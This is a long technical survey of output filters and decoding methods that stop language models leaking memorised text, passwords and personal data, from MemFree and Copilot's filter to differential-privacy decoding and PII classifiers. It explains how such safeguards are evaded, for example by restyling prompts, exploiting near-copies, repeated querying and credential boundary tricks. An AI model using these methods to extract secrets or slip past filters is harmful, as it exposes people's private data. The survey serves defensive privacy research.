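A filter that blocks ten-token runs copied from the training data can miss a number that the model repeats exactly. Suppose the training data contains a nine-digit identity number and the model uses one token per digit. Any ten-token run that contains the whole number also contains one neighbouring token. If the model gives the number in a new sentence, with different tokens on either side, no run matches and the filter misses all nine digits. Many models group digits in threes, which would make the number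 only three tokens long and the filter even less likely to match.

If the attacker instead supplies the exact words that came before the number, MemFree blocks the first digit. The model may then give a wrong first digit followed by the correct other eight, because every later ten-token run that reaches into the number includes the wrong digit and so no longer matches the training text. An attacker who knows the rule has nine candidates left, which reduces the uncertainty from 29.9 bits to 3.2. A 128-bit key written as 32 hexadecimal characters, one token each, is only somewhat better protected. MemFree would change the first, eleventh, twenty-first and thirty-first characters, leaving $15^4$ or about 50,000 candidates, which is under 16 bits. A service that locks an account after a few failed attempts could keep an attacker from trying them all, but a program that can test keys offline would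 do so in moments.

### How much memorised text is only approximately the same

These near-copies also affect how researchers measure memorisation. Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as approximately memorised if its BLEU score exceeded 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. When the model ran without a filter, they counted up to twice as many memorised passages this way as by exact matching. They warn that the score can produce both false positives and false negatives.

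Its errors are easiest to see in computer code, much of which is predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applies the same threshold to Python functions. OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6 per cent of them almost verbatim, but a reference model used as a control completed 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent were matched by OLMo 3 but not by the reference model.

A more precise approach is to count edits. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the paper that introduced constrained beam search, treats a 50-token continuation as a near-copy if it is at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the original. Including near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to at least 2.57 per cent, while the rate for articles newer than the training data stayed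 near zero. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, it added 1,606 passages. Top-40 sampling could never produce the exact text of 1,289 of these, yet one of them had an 86 per cent chance of appearing in some near-identical form. Typical differences were as small as a space after a dash.

These probabilities show how little retroactive censoring may achieve. Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly 14 per cent of the time, and exactly or nearly so at least 72 per cent of the time. If a system discarded every exact copy and tried again, it would still return a near-copy in at least two cases out of three:

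$$\frac{0.716-0.143}{1-0.143}\approx 0.67$$

A developer cannot fix this by adding every near-copy to the Bloom filter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. A looser comparison, such as a similarity score, does not require listing the variants, but it needs a threshold, and the results for code suggest how often such a threshold would flag text that the model had not memorised. But a strict threshold would miss real leaks, because Ko and colleagues found that continuations with up to ten mismatches in 50 tokens kept most of the original meaning.

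### GitHub Copilot's filter in 2022 and now

GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as a programmer types, brought this kind of filter to many users. In June 2022 it added an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Ippolito and colleagues tested the option that year. They did not know exactly how it worked, but it appeared to censor output retroactively.

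When researchers gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, the filter blocked the rest as intended. When they rewrote the opening in a different comment style, or with variable names in another language, Copilot continued in the new style and produced the whole function. Other suggestions passed the filter without a rewritten prompt, because Copilot had changed the capitalisation, made a small mistake or used different whitespace. The whitespace cases were surprising because GitHub's documentation said that the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

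The same thing happened with English text in models that had no such filter. The researchers gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences. The newer version continued 30 of them almost verbatim. It did so for 25 when the spaces were doubled, 25 when the text was in lower case, and 13 when it was in capitals. A filter that compared exact characters would have missed the restyled copies.

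Copilot's matching feature has changed since then. In August 2023 GitHub began testing a version that shows where matching code appears and under which licence (GitHub, 2023), and later made it generally available. Customers can now block matching suggestions or allow them with this information. The check has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files. According to GitHub's current documentation, the feature compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with all public repositories on the site, and finds matches for fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. No published test appears to have repeated the 2022 attacks on the current version.

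The feature deals with licensing and would make a poor safeguard for credentials. Most keys are much shorter than 150 characters, so a key in newly written code would not produce a match. The index leaves out private repositories and anything outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, and it may lack code from repositories deleted before the last refresh. If a programmer publishes a key by mistake and quickly deletes the repository, the key may therefore be missing from the index, but any copy that a model has already memorised stays in its weights. If a customer allows matches, the feature links to the file that contains them, which helps the customer check the licence but does not protect a leaked password.

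### Rewriting the copied parts

Later methods try to remove near-copies as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, proposed BloomScrub, which has a second model rewrite whatever the first model copied once it has finished its answer. The program standardizes spaces, punctuation and capitals in the protected texts, then stores every 25-character run in a Bloom filter. Standardizing the text removes several of the differences that let copies past Copilot's filter. The program joins overlapping matches into longer quotations, has the second model rephrase them, and checks the result again. If a quotation above the permitted length remains after several rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

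The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on news articles and asked it to continue them. About 20 per cent of its ordinary responses contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. After rewriting, at most 0.1 per cent did. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9 per cent of responses for one collection of articles and 5.6 per cent for the other. Some of these were names with no sensible rephrasing, such as a church's 62-character name. Refusals reduced both percentages to zero.

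| Method | Longest match, *New York Times* articles | Longest match, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters |
| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters |

MemFree also left more of the surrounding text unchanged, because it alters only the last token of a forbidden run. Sometimes it introduced an error, such as an extra space or a missing word ending, and the passage stayed almost as close to the training text.

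Rewriting suits copyright because copyright protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether BloomScrub preserved the facts, and found that it did, with almost no loss in question-answering. Preserving the facts is the wrong goal for a medical record, because a perfect paraphrase of the sentence about Maria Ortega would pass the filter and disclose everything that the original did. Passwords and card numbers cannot be paraphrased, but they may be too short for BloomScrub to detect. It looks for matching runs of 25 characters, so the rewriting model would be told to change a 16-digit card number only if some of the surrounding text also matched.

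### Changing what the model computes

Other methods need no list of protected text at the time of use. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) looked for internal features of a model that respond more strongly to copyrighted text than to general text, and switched them off during generation. They measured each method's win rate, which is how often its output was less similar to the original than a randomly chosen competitor's. With Gemma 2 9B, SCOPE's win rate was 71.7 per cent on news and 70.9 per cent on books, compared with 64.5 and 49.0 per cent for MemFree. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 67.3 to 66.7 per cent. The win rate ranks methods but does not measure how much copied text remains, and the experiment did not include personal data or credentials.

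A reduction in exact copies can come with more near-copies. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model's internal activity away from memorised text. In Pythia 2.8B, a weak shift increased the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original but not identical. The score used to measure this closeness cannot distinguish leaked information from ordinary similarity, but the result shows that a fall in exact matches alone does not establish that a method works.

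The same problem affects the result that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) report in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They removed the attention heads (components that relate each token to earlier ones) that a model could do without on a standard language test. GPT-2 XL lost 729 of its 1,200 heads and reproduced 473 memorised passages instead of 5,540, while its score on that test improved. Across three models, the number of reproduced passages fell by 44 to 94 per cent. They counted only exact matches under greedy decoding, and they warn that other decoding methods or longer prompts might still recover the text.

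There is better evidence that TokenSwap works against near-copies. The method, described in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025), runs a second, very small model alongside the main one. The small model has memorised little but is good at grammar, so it supplies the probabilities for 110 common words such as "the" and "in". These words made up about 23 per cent of a sample of text, so a long memorised passage contains many points where the small model may produce a different word and divert the main model from the passage.

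On 184 passages that Pythia 6.9B was known to have memorised, TokenSwap reduced exact reproduction from 65 to 6 per cent. It also reduced a score for near-copying, which measures the longest sequence of shared words even with other words in between, from 0.80 to 0.38. In He and colleagues' comparison, TokenSwap removed at least 75 per cent of the difference in copying for five of the six pairs of models, while MemFree did so for one. They object that small models also memorise very common passages, and that TokenSwap does not prevent copying that avoids the chosen words.

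Prashant and colleagues deliberately left digits out of the 110 words whose probabilities TokenSwap takes from a small model, because that model's guesses would ruin arithmetic. So once the main model has started on a memorised card number, TokenSwap does not change the probability of any correct digit.

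## Can decoding come with a mathematical guarantee?

A decoding method can guarantee that a model is at most a fixed number of times as likely to emit a memorised string as a model not trained on that string. This limit protects a random key far better than a PIN, because a PIN is much easier to emit by chance. It does not cover secrets in the context. Neither MemFree nor TokenSwap guarantees such a limit for every memorised string.

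Decoding methods with such a guarantee compare or combine several models. Suppose a hospital splits its letters into two halves and trains a model on each. Both models learn medical English, but only one has a given patient's phone number in its training data. A system that favours text to which both models assign a high probability will still write medical English but will rarely produce the number.

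### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition. For each protected item $C$, they choose a "safe" model trained without it. A model $p$ is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected item, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)\ \le\ 2^{k}\cdot \text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Summing over all outputs that contain a given string shows that the same limit applies to the probability of emitting that string. A safe model that has never seen a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If $k=5$, the protected model can emit the PIN at most 32 times as often, or 0.32 per cent of the time. For a random 128-bit key, the same $k$ gives a limit of $2^5\times 2^{-128}=2^{-123}$, or about one in $10^{37}$. In both cases the limit equals the chance of guessing a secret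 with five fewer bits of entropy, which matters for the PIN but hardly at all for the key.

To build such a model, the developer splits the data so that each protected item falls in only one half, trains models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the halves, and combines them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and dividing by it makes these minimums add up to one. The guarantee for prompt $x$ is $k_x=\log_2(1/Z(x))$, so it is strong when the two models mostly agree. If one model emits a memorised sixteen-digit card number half the time, the other emits it with probability $10^{-16}$, and $Z(x)$ is one half, then the combined model emits it with probability $2\times10^{-16}$.

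Nobody can compute this minimum over all possible replies of a language model, so Vyas and colleagues applied it to one token at a time. With two models of 350 million parameters, the average $k_x$ was about 7 per cent of the next token's entropy, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either original model.

That average can hide what happens inside a memorised string. Suppose $q_1$ gives each correct digit of a PIN a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest among the nine wrong digits, while $q_2$ gives every digit 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 for the correct digit and 0.05 for the wrong ones combined. After rescaling, the correct digit has a probability of two thirds, and the whole PIN is still generated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent from $q_1$ alone. The theorem holds, but $k_x$ has grown to almost 11 bits over four digits. For a 128-bit key written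 as 32 hexadecimal characters, the same calculation gives a $k_x$ of about 101 bits and a one in 148 million chance of generating the whole key. That is a large improvement on the 19 per cent from $q_1$ alone, but it leaves only 27 bits of protection.

Anchored Decoding lets a developer set in advance how far a large model's output may diverge from that of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the program mixes the two models' predictions, staying as close to the large model's as the divergence budget allows. It carries unused budget forward, and starts with less if the prompt contains tokens to which the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does, a sign of memorisation. The method removed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the large and small models in all six pairs tested, and slowed generation with Llama 3.1 70B by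 a factor of only 1.1.

Its main guarantee limits the average divergence, which can stay low even if the model occasionally leaks a complete secret. A model that emits a 128-bit key 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model has an average divergence of only about 1.2 bits. He and colleagues also built a version with a worst-case guarantee, which wrote more fluently for a given reduction in copying but got fewer facts right. Even their smallest budget, 0.1 per token, adds up to 20 over a 200-token reply. A worst-case limit of 20 bits would allow a string's probability to increase about a millionfold, which is enough to make a PIN certain but would still leave 108 bits of uncertainty about a 128-bit key.

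### Objections to the definition

In the digit example, the guarantee weakened because the two models disagreed. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that such disagreement can allow verbatim copying. Its example is a training method that stores each work under a short description of its ideas and returns the work when a user types that description. Only one of the two models has stored the protected work, and it gives every other output a probability of zero. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is therefore zero for every output except that work, and rescaling raises the work's probability to one. The original theorem still holds, because $k_x$ is enormous for that prompt.

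A model with $k$ fixed for every prompt can still leak training data through repeated questions. Cohen constructs a model that replies with one bit, slightly biased towards a chosen bit of the training data. With $k=0.1$, the reply matches the data about 53.6 per cent of the time. An attacker can ask about 3,700 times per bit and take the majority answer. This recovers a 128-bit key with at least 99 per cent probability in fewer than half a million requests, even though no single reply contains the key.

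Repetition also makes the model more likely to output the PIN verbatim, as it does with ordinary sampling. At 0.32 per cent per reply, the PIN has a 27 per cent chance of appearing in 100 replies. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi used repetition against protected image generators in *VA3* (2023), asking many times and keeping the image closest to a target. Cohen reports that this raised the success rate from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent with the original captions, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent with optimised prompts. He considers this strong evidence of a weakness, but notes that the attack used a modified algorithm to which the original theorem does not directly apply.

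Cohen shares other critics' doubt that developers can deduplicate training data well enough. He also accepts the legal objection that a defendant cannot escape a copyright claim by showing that the same text could have come from elsewhere. He still thinks near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings. His own alternative protects users who would not have copied a work if the model had no access to it. He proves that differentially private training meets this standard if each protected work appears in only one training item, but the limit on the risk grows with the number of works, so he calls the result mostly theoretical.

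The most important limitation for sensitive strings, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, is that they designed the definition for copyright and do not claim that it protects privacy. A few leaked bits rarely infringe copyright, but they may reveal a diagnosis or most of a PIN.

### Private prediction and the privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. For datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in that person's data, a system $A$ must satisfy, for every set of outputs $S$,

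$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The probability $\delta$ allows for rare failures. Experiments commonly use $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. At these values $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981, so the inequality would allow a model to emit a random four-digit PIN up to about 30 per cent of the time. For a 128-bit key the first term is negligible, and the limit is $\delta$, or one in 100,000. A particular system's accounting may give tighter limits.

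Private training uses the privacy budget once, while producing the weights. Private prediction leaves the weights unprotected and applies the guarantee to the tokens that users receive. Each token uses part of the same budget, even when the tokens go to different users, because those users might combine what they receive.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called PMixED. It works as follows:

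1. The developer divides the private text into $N$ separate parts and fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each.
2. For each new token, the program picks a few of these copies at random.
3. It mixes each chosen copy's probabilities $p_i$ with the public model's probabilities $p_0$, giving $\lambda_i p_i+(1-\lambda_i)p_0$. It sets $\lambda_i$ as high as the token's share of the budget allows.
4. It averages the mixtures and draws a token at random. If it picked no copies, the public model supplies the token.

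If the developer plans for $T$ tokens, each token receives an equal share of the total budget. Planning for a longer output therefore lowers $\lambda_i$ and moves every prediction towards the public model. The protection depends partly on drawing each token at random, so Flemings and colleagues do not extend the guarantee to greedy decoding or top-k sampling. A service using PMixED could not let its users set the temperature to zero.

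PMixED's developers tested it with 80 copies of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and a budget of $\varepsilon=8$ for 1,024 tokens. The program picked each copy 3 per cent of the time, so for about 9 per cent of tokens it picked none and used the public model alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 38.63 for the public model, 31.95 for PMixED and 25.11 for a model fine-tuned without privacy. PMixED beat private training by about one point of perplexity, but at budgets between 2 and 4 it did little better than the public model.

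A follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), adapts the privacy accounting to the data, which can reduce the privacy loss from suitable queries. The total loss then depends on which questions people ask, so the developer cannot set it in advance.

### Adding noise only where models disagree

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (September 2026), Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani proposed a method that loses much less accuracy as the output grows. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer makes 128 overlapping subsets of the private records, with each record in exactly 64, and trains a small add-on to a public model on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, counts as the real one, and the method is designed to hide which one.

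At each step the public model proposes 200 candidate tokens, and each of the 128 models votes for one. The program adds random noise to the real model's vote and releases the token with the highest score among those that received votes. The amount of noise depends on how much the models disagree, weighted by how likely each is to be the real one given the output so far. If all 128 agree, the token reveals nothing about which model is real and needs no noise. With greedy voting, they all agreed at 83 per cent of positions.

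If each token has a budget $b$, $T$ tokens give at most $bT$ nats of information about the real selection (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With $b=2^{-32}$, an attacker who sees a million tokens could be right about whether a given record was in the real selection at most 51.08 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The limit becomes useless after about three billion tokens, which a million users would reach at 3,000 tokens each. An operator could choose a smaller $b$, since accuracy barely changed across the budgets tested.

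Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their method with their own implementation of PMixED on the same 2,048 Wikipedia articles. They set both so that an attacker could identify membership at most 73.1 per cent of the time, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx1$. The table gives the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly. The public model alone scored 24.4 per cent. The PMixED columns use two ways of converting its budget, one more favourable to PMixED.

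| Tokens released | PAC-private | PMixED, favourable | PMixED, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9 | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| 1,000 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 24.4 |

At a million tokens, PMixED answered 85 per cent of queries from the public model alone under the favourable conversion and 98 per cent under the strict one. The small collection limited PMixED to 32 copies instead of 80, which may have put it at a disadvantage. At the same attack limit, differential privacy is also the stronger guarantee, because it holds for every possible dataset, while the PAC limit assumes the real selection was chosen at random.

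The PAC guarantee also does not stop the model from emitting a secret. The researchers planted a string and made each model vote for it if that model's selection included it. At $b=2^{-16}$, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real selection contained the string, yet the system emitted it about half the time either way. Near access-freeness and differential privacy compare the system with one that never saw the string, whereas here half of the voting models have always seen it. The analysis also assumes that the attacker already knows every record and doesn't know only which selection is real. But a reply containing a patient's phone number discloses it to anyone who didn't already know it, whichever selection was real.

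The paired-bits release that Kaplan and colleagues describe has the opposite weakness. It resists extraction but fails a membership test. A developer who wants to keep passwords out of replies therefore needs a guarantee against extraction, which a good score on membership tests does not provide.

### What the guarantees require and leave out

These guarantees depend on dividing the training data correctly. PMixED's guarantee covers one part of the data as a unit, so it protects a person fully only if all of that person's records are in the same part. Under the basic form of differential privacy, with $\delta=0$, the $\varepsilon$ for a secret doubles if the secret appears in two parts. For near access-freeness, Vyas and colleagues show that a string found in $m$ training items may require $m+1$ separate models, so that at least one is trained without it. An email signature copied into 30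 messages could require 31 models. If the developer misses a copy and every model learns the string, their predictions will agree and the system will not distinguish the string from common knowledge.

The same thing happens to a password in the system prompt. Every model, including the safe one, has the password in its input and can copy it, so a cap of $2^k$ times the safe model's probability doesn't limit disclosure. In the PAC method, all 128 models could vote for each character of the password, and the program would then add no noise. Vyas and colleagues accept this outcome for copyright, where a user who pastes in a text and gets it back learns nothing new, but a visitor could learn an operator's password this way.

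Private prediction also does not protect information that the public model learned from its own training data. Flemings and colleagues use GPT-2 as their public model and warn that researchers have extracted personal information from it. The guarantees also do not protect against someone who has the weights, since Vyas and colleagues note that their protected model could contain a full copy of its training data.

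Running several models is slower than running one, but the slowdown can be much smaller than the number of models. The PAC method evaluated its 128 models together and was five times slower than a single model. None of the papers on these methods reports their use in a large commercial model. Anchored Decoding has come closest in scale, with tests on open models of 70 billion parameters or more, while the PMixED and PAC experiments used versions of GPT-2.

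## How do classifier filters recognise personal data and credentials, and what do they miss?

An output filter checks the model's reply, so it can catch a password whether the model memorised it or copied it from the system prompt. A classifier filter has no list of the secrets, so it relies on a string's form and surroundings. It is good at finding strings with a fixed format, such as many API keys, but much worse at finding weak passwords, names, addresses or anything written in an unusual way.

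### Patterns and checksums

The simplest filters use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a string's form. A rule for keys from SendGrid, an email service, can require "SG", a full stop, and blocks of 22 and 43 permitted characters. Hardly any other text has that form, so the rule raises few false alarms. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) calls such keys provider secrets, because a particular service issues them. Passwords, private keys and other strings that belong to no particular service are generic secrets.

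Sixteen digits in a row could be a card number or an order number. A filter can test them with the Luhn checksum. The filter doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. Only one random number in ten passes, so the test removes nine tenths of accidental matches.

The checksum also lets some real leaks through. If a model reproduces a card number with one wrong digit, the number fails the test and the filter ignores it. An attacker who suspects a single error then has only 16 corrections to try, because at each position exactly one digit restores the checksum. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, built a detector for Cisco that flags anything presented as a card number, valid or not. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

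A pattern can also fail because of the characters next to the string. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings in source code. The paper's own 43-rule scanner detected at least 99.76 per cent of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33 per cent when the credential ended in a hyphen. Five rules caused the drop because they required a word boundary at the end of the credential, and regular expressions recognise no such boundary between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark. Two of the rules missed these credentials completely. The other three matched a shortened credential, which in an output filter would leave the end visible. For one common token format, the fault affects about one real token in 64. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepted only certain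 characters after a credential, a separate fault that affected six of the nine credential types it could detect.

### Why a randomness rule misses "summer2024"

Passwords have no fixed format, so secret scanners also flag strings with a high character entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of a string's characters that are $c$, this equals

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

By default, the free scanner *detect secrets* flags strings in base64, a 64-character alphabet common in keys, if their entropy exceeds 4.5 bits per character. For hexadecimal strings, the threshold is 3.0. A random 40-character base64 key averages about 4.8 bits per character, and a random 128-bit key in hexadecimal about 3.6, so the scanner usually flags both.

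The password "summer2024" has ten characters. Two of them, "m" and "2", appear twice, and the other six appear once:

$$H=2\times 0.2\log_2 5+6\times 0.1\log_2 10\approx 2.9$$

This is far below 4.5. No string of fewer than 23 characters can exceed that limit, even if all its characters are different, so the rule also misses a random 12-character password. IBM's *detect-secrets*, a version of the same tool, comes with the advice that lower limits find more secrets but produce more false positives. Any limit low enough to catch "summer2024" would also catch the word "background", which scores 3.3.

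Scanners can reduce false alarms by adding other conditions. GitGuardian's *generic high entropy secret* rule applies only to values of at least 16 characters assigned to a variable whose name contains a word such as "secret" or "token". The length requirement again excludes "summer2024". Yelp (2018), which created the original *detect secrets*, acknowledged that an entropy rule may miss inherently bad passwords. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post about possible replacements, finds entropy decent at removing false positives but poor for generic secrets.

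Rules that look for randomness catch unguessable keys but miss the passwords that are easiest to guess. If an attacker knows that a password is a season followed by one of the last 50 years, there are only 200 candidates, or about 7.6 bits of entropy. GitHub added a language model to its scanner in 2024 to find passwords because regular expressions work best on the strict formats that providers define, according to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*.

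### Named-entity recognisers

Names have no fixed format and aren't made of random characters, so filters can find them with a named-entity recogniser, a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations using the surrounding words. Presidio, a free tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a recogniser with patterns for card numbers, phone numbers and other structured data.

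In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every US social security number and IP address in two test sets, one of them made up of unfamiliar kinds of text. On the unfamiliar text, the recogniser spaCy found 95.1 per cent of people's names. A general-purpose language model had the best overall score but missed 22.3 per cent of the names.

Presidio did far worse on the different data in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. It found 7 per cent of the items rated highly sensitive, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 2 per cent of details that the text gave only in part. These findings are compatible with the earlier result if Presidio is excellent on the formats its patterns cover and poor on most others.

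### Inside OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A token classifier labels every token in a text, so one model can find names, numbers and passwords together. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter in April, with weights that anyone can download. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

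*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers adapted a small language model that generated text from left to right. They replaced its output layer, which scored possible next tokens, with one that scores privacy labels for the current token. They also let each token draw on later text as well as earlier text, up to 128 tokens in each direction in each of the model's eight layers. The model can therefore use identifying words that follow a number, as in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number". Finally, the developers trained the converted model on labelled text.

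Privacy Filter has eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets, which include passwords and API keys. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of a string, or as the whole string. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33.

If "Ben" and "Morgan" are one token each, the correct labels for "Ben Morgan lives" are beginning of name, end of name and ordinary text. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could give an impossible sequence, such as the beginning of a name followed by the inside of a phone number. Privacy Filter therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the valid sequence of labels $y_1,\dots,y_T$ with the highest total score. Leaving out the terms for the start and end of the text, the score is

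$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t(y_t)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}b(y_{t-1},y_t)$$

Here $s_t(y_t)$ is the classifier's score for a label at position $t$, and $b$ adjusts the score for each move from one label to the next. Impossible moves have a score of minus infinity. At each position, the algorithm keeps only the best sequence ending in each of the 33 labels, so it does not have to compare all $33^T$ sequences.

Operators can change six of these adjustments to trade precision for recall. Suppose a password is a single token, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3 of being a secret and 0.7 of being ordinary text. With no adjustment, the filter leaves it visible. If the operator adds 1 to the log-probability for starting a sensitive string, the threshold for redaction falls to 0.27, and the filter redacts the password along with every harmless token that scores above 0.27.

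### How well Privacy Filter finds secrets

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on prepared text, not on the output of a live chatbot. One test used CredData, a collection of code files containing real credentials and strings that resemble them. Privacy Filter found 96.5 per cent of the tokens that belonged to credentials, and about 75 per cent of the tokens it flagged were correct. It was less accurate at marking where each credential began and ended, scoring 0.62 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. If a boundary error exposes one digit of a random PIN, an attacker can rule out 90 per cent of the possible PINs.

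Another test used invented sentences to measure how much the filter depends on clues such as "my password is". The table gives OpenAI's figures for the percentage of each kind of string that the filter found.

| Category | Clue before the value | Clue after the value | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 71 | 42 | 36 |
| Phone numbers | 92 | 57 | 32 |
| Account numbers | 100 | 92 | 80 |
| Email addresses | 100 | 97 | 96 |

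A filter can recognise an email address without context, but a password often looks like an ordinary word or product code. In this test, at least 98 per cent of the filter's "secret" labels were correct, so its main error was missing secrets. Such misses are a problem for a chatbot because its reply may contain only the password, while the only clue to what it is appears in the user's question. An operator could also give the filter the question, but OpenAI did not test this.

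Unusual formatting also reduced detection. Across several kinds of personal data, recall was 63 per cent with extra spaces and 67 per cent with digits written as words, but still 91 per cent when similar-looking symbols replaced some characters. Recall also fell when a sentence gave a code word for a piece of data and the value appeared much later. Even with a clue before the value, recall was lower in Russian (79 per cent) and Turkish (72 per cent) than in English (96 per cent).

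Results from independent tests vary widely. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 benchmarks without further training. It found 82 per cent of the personal data in a set of medical questions, but only 32 per cent of what it flagged was correct. On English financial text, the figures were 49 per cent and 64 per cent. Its average F1 score was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for people's names.

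Uppala also found scores of only 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 for names in Farsi. These names came from general-knowledge text, and languages in the Latin alphabet also averaged only 0.21. Privacy Filter is trained to leave public figures' names visible, which may explain part of the low scores, though not the large gap between alphabets.

*Technical deep dive*, from Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector, reports that the filter's recall at default settings was 10 per cent on web text and 38 per cent on health records. Even allowing for the company's interest, the results vary enough to support OpenAI's advice to test the filter on one's own text. Further training can improve it greatly, as on a collection of medical and legal questions, where training on a tenth of the available examples raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96.

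### Language models as judges

An operator can also describe a privacy policy in words and ask a general-purpose language model whether a reply breaks it. This method suits personal details that can be recognised only from the meaning of a passage, and the operator can change the policy without retraining a model. It is slower and more expensive than using a small classifier.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested judges and simpler filters on the output of language models. They placed 11 kinds of invented personal data in prompts to six models, then asked the models for the data with and without step-by-step reasoning. The filters checked both the reasoning and the answers. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, had a recall of 85 per cent. GLiNER2, a small entity recogniser that looks for categories the user names, reached 56 per cent. A judge based on the smaller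 o4-mini reached 49 per cent, and pattern rules reached 41 per cent.

The ranking changed when the researchers gave card and social security numbers nine times the weight of names. GLiNER2 then had an F1 score of 0.84, ahead of Opus at 0.74, because Opus missed some of the most sensitive numbers. Opus's weighted score also varied widely, from over 0.99 on the output of Llama 3.3 and Mixtral to only 0.26 on that of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. While developing the judges, Ahrend and colleagues noticed that a judge that writes a long explanation may repeat the data it should protect, so they required replies in a short, fixed format.

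### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if secrets are rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 contains a secret, and that a filter catches every secret but also flags 1 per cent of harmless replies. In a million replies there are 100 secrets, and the filter raises 9,999 false alarms. About 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore false. If a share $\pi$ of replies contain secrets, the filter's recall is $r$ and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

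$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The 75 per cent precision on CredData therefore does not predict precision in a chat product, where credentials are far rarer.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold, the score at which it acts, but the filter then misses more secrets. Hsu and Berlin measured this trade-off by setting each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and then testing its recall on labelled data. Fastino's version of GLiNER2 found 81.5 per cent of card numbers in one dataset when it could wrongly flag at most 0.25 per cent of conversations, and 56.8 per cent when the limit was 0.1 per cent. The table applies these rates to a million replies, of which 100 contain a card number.

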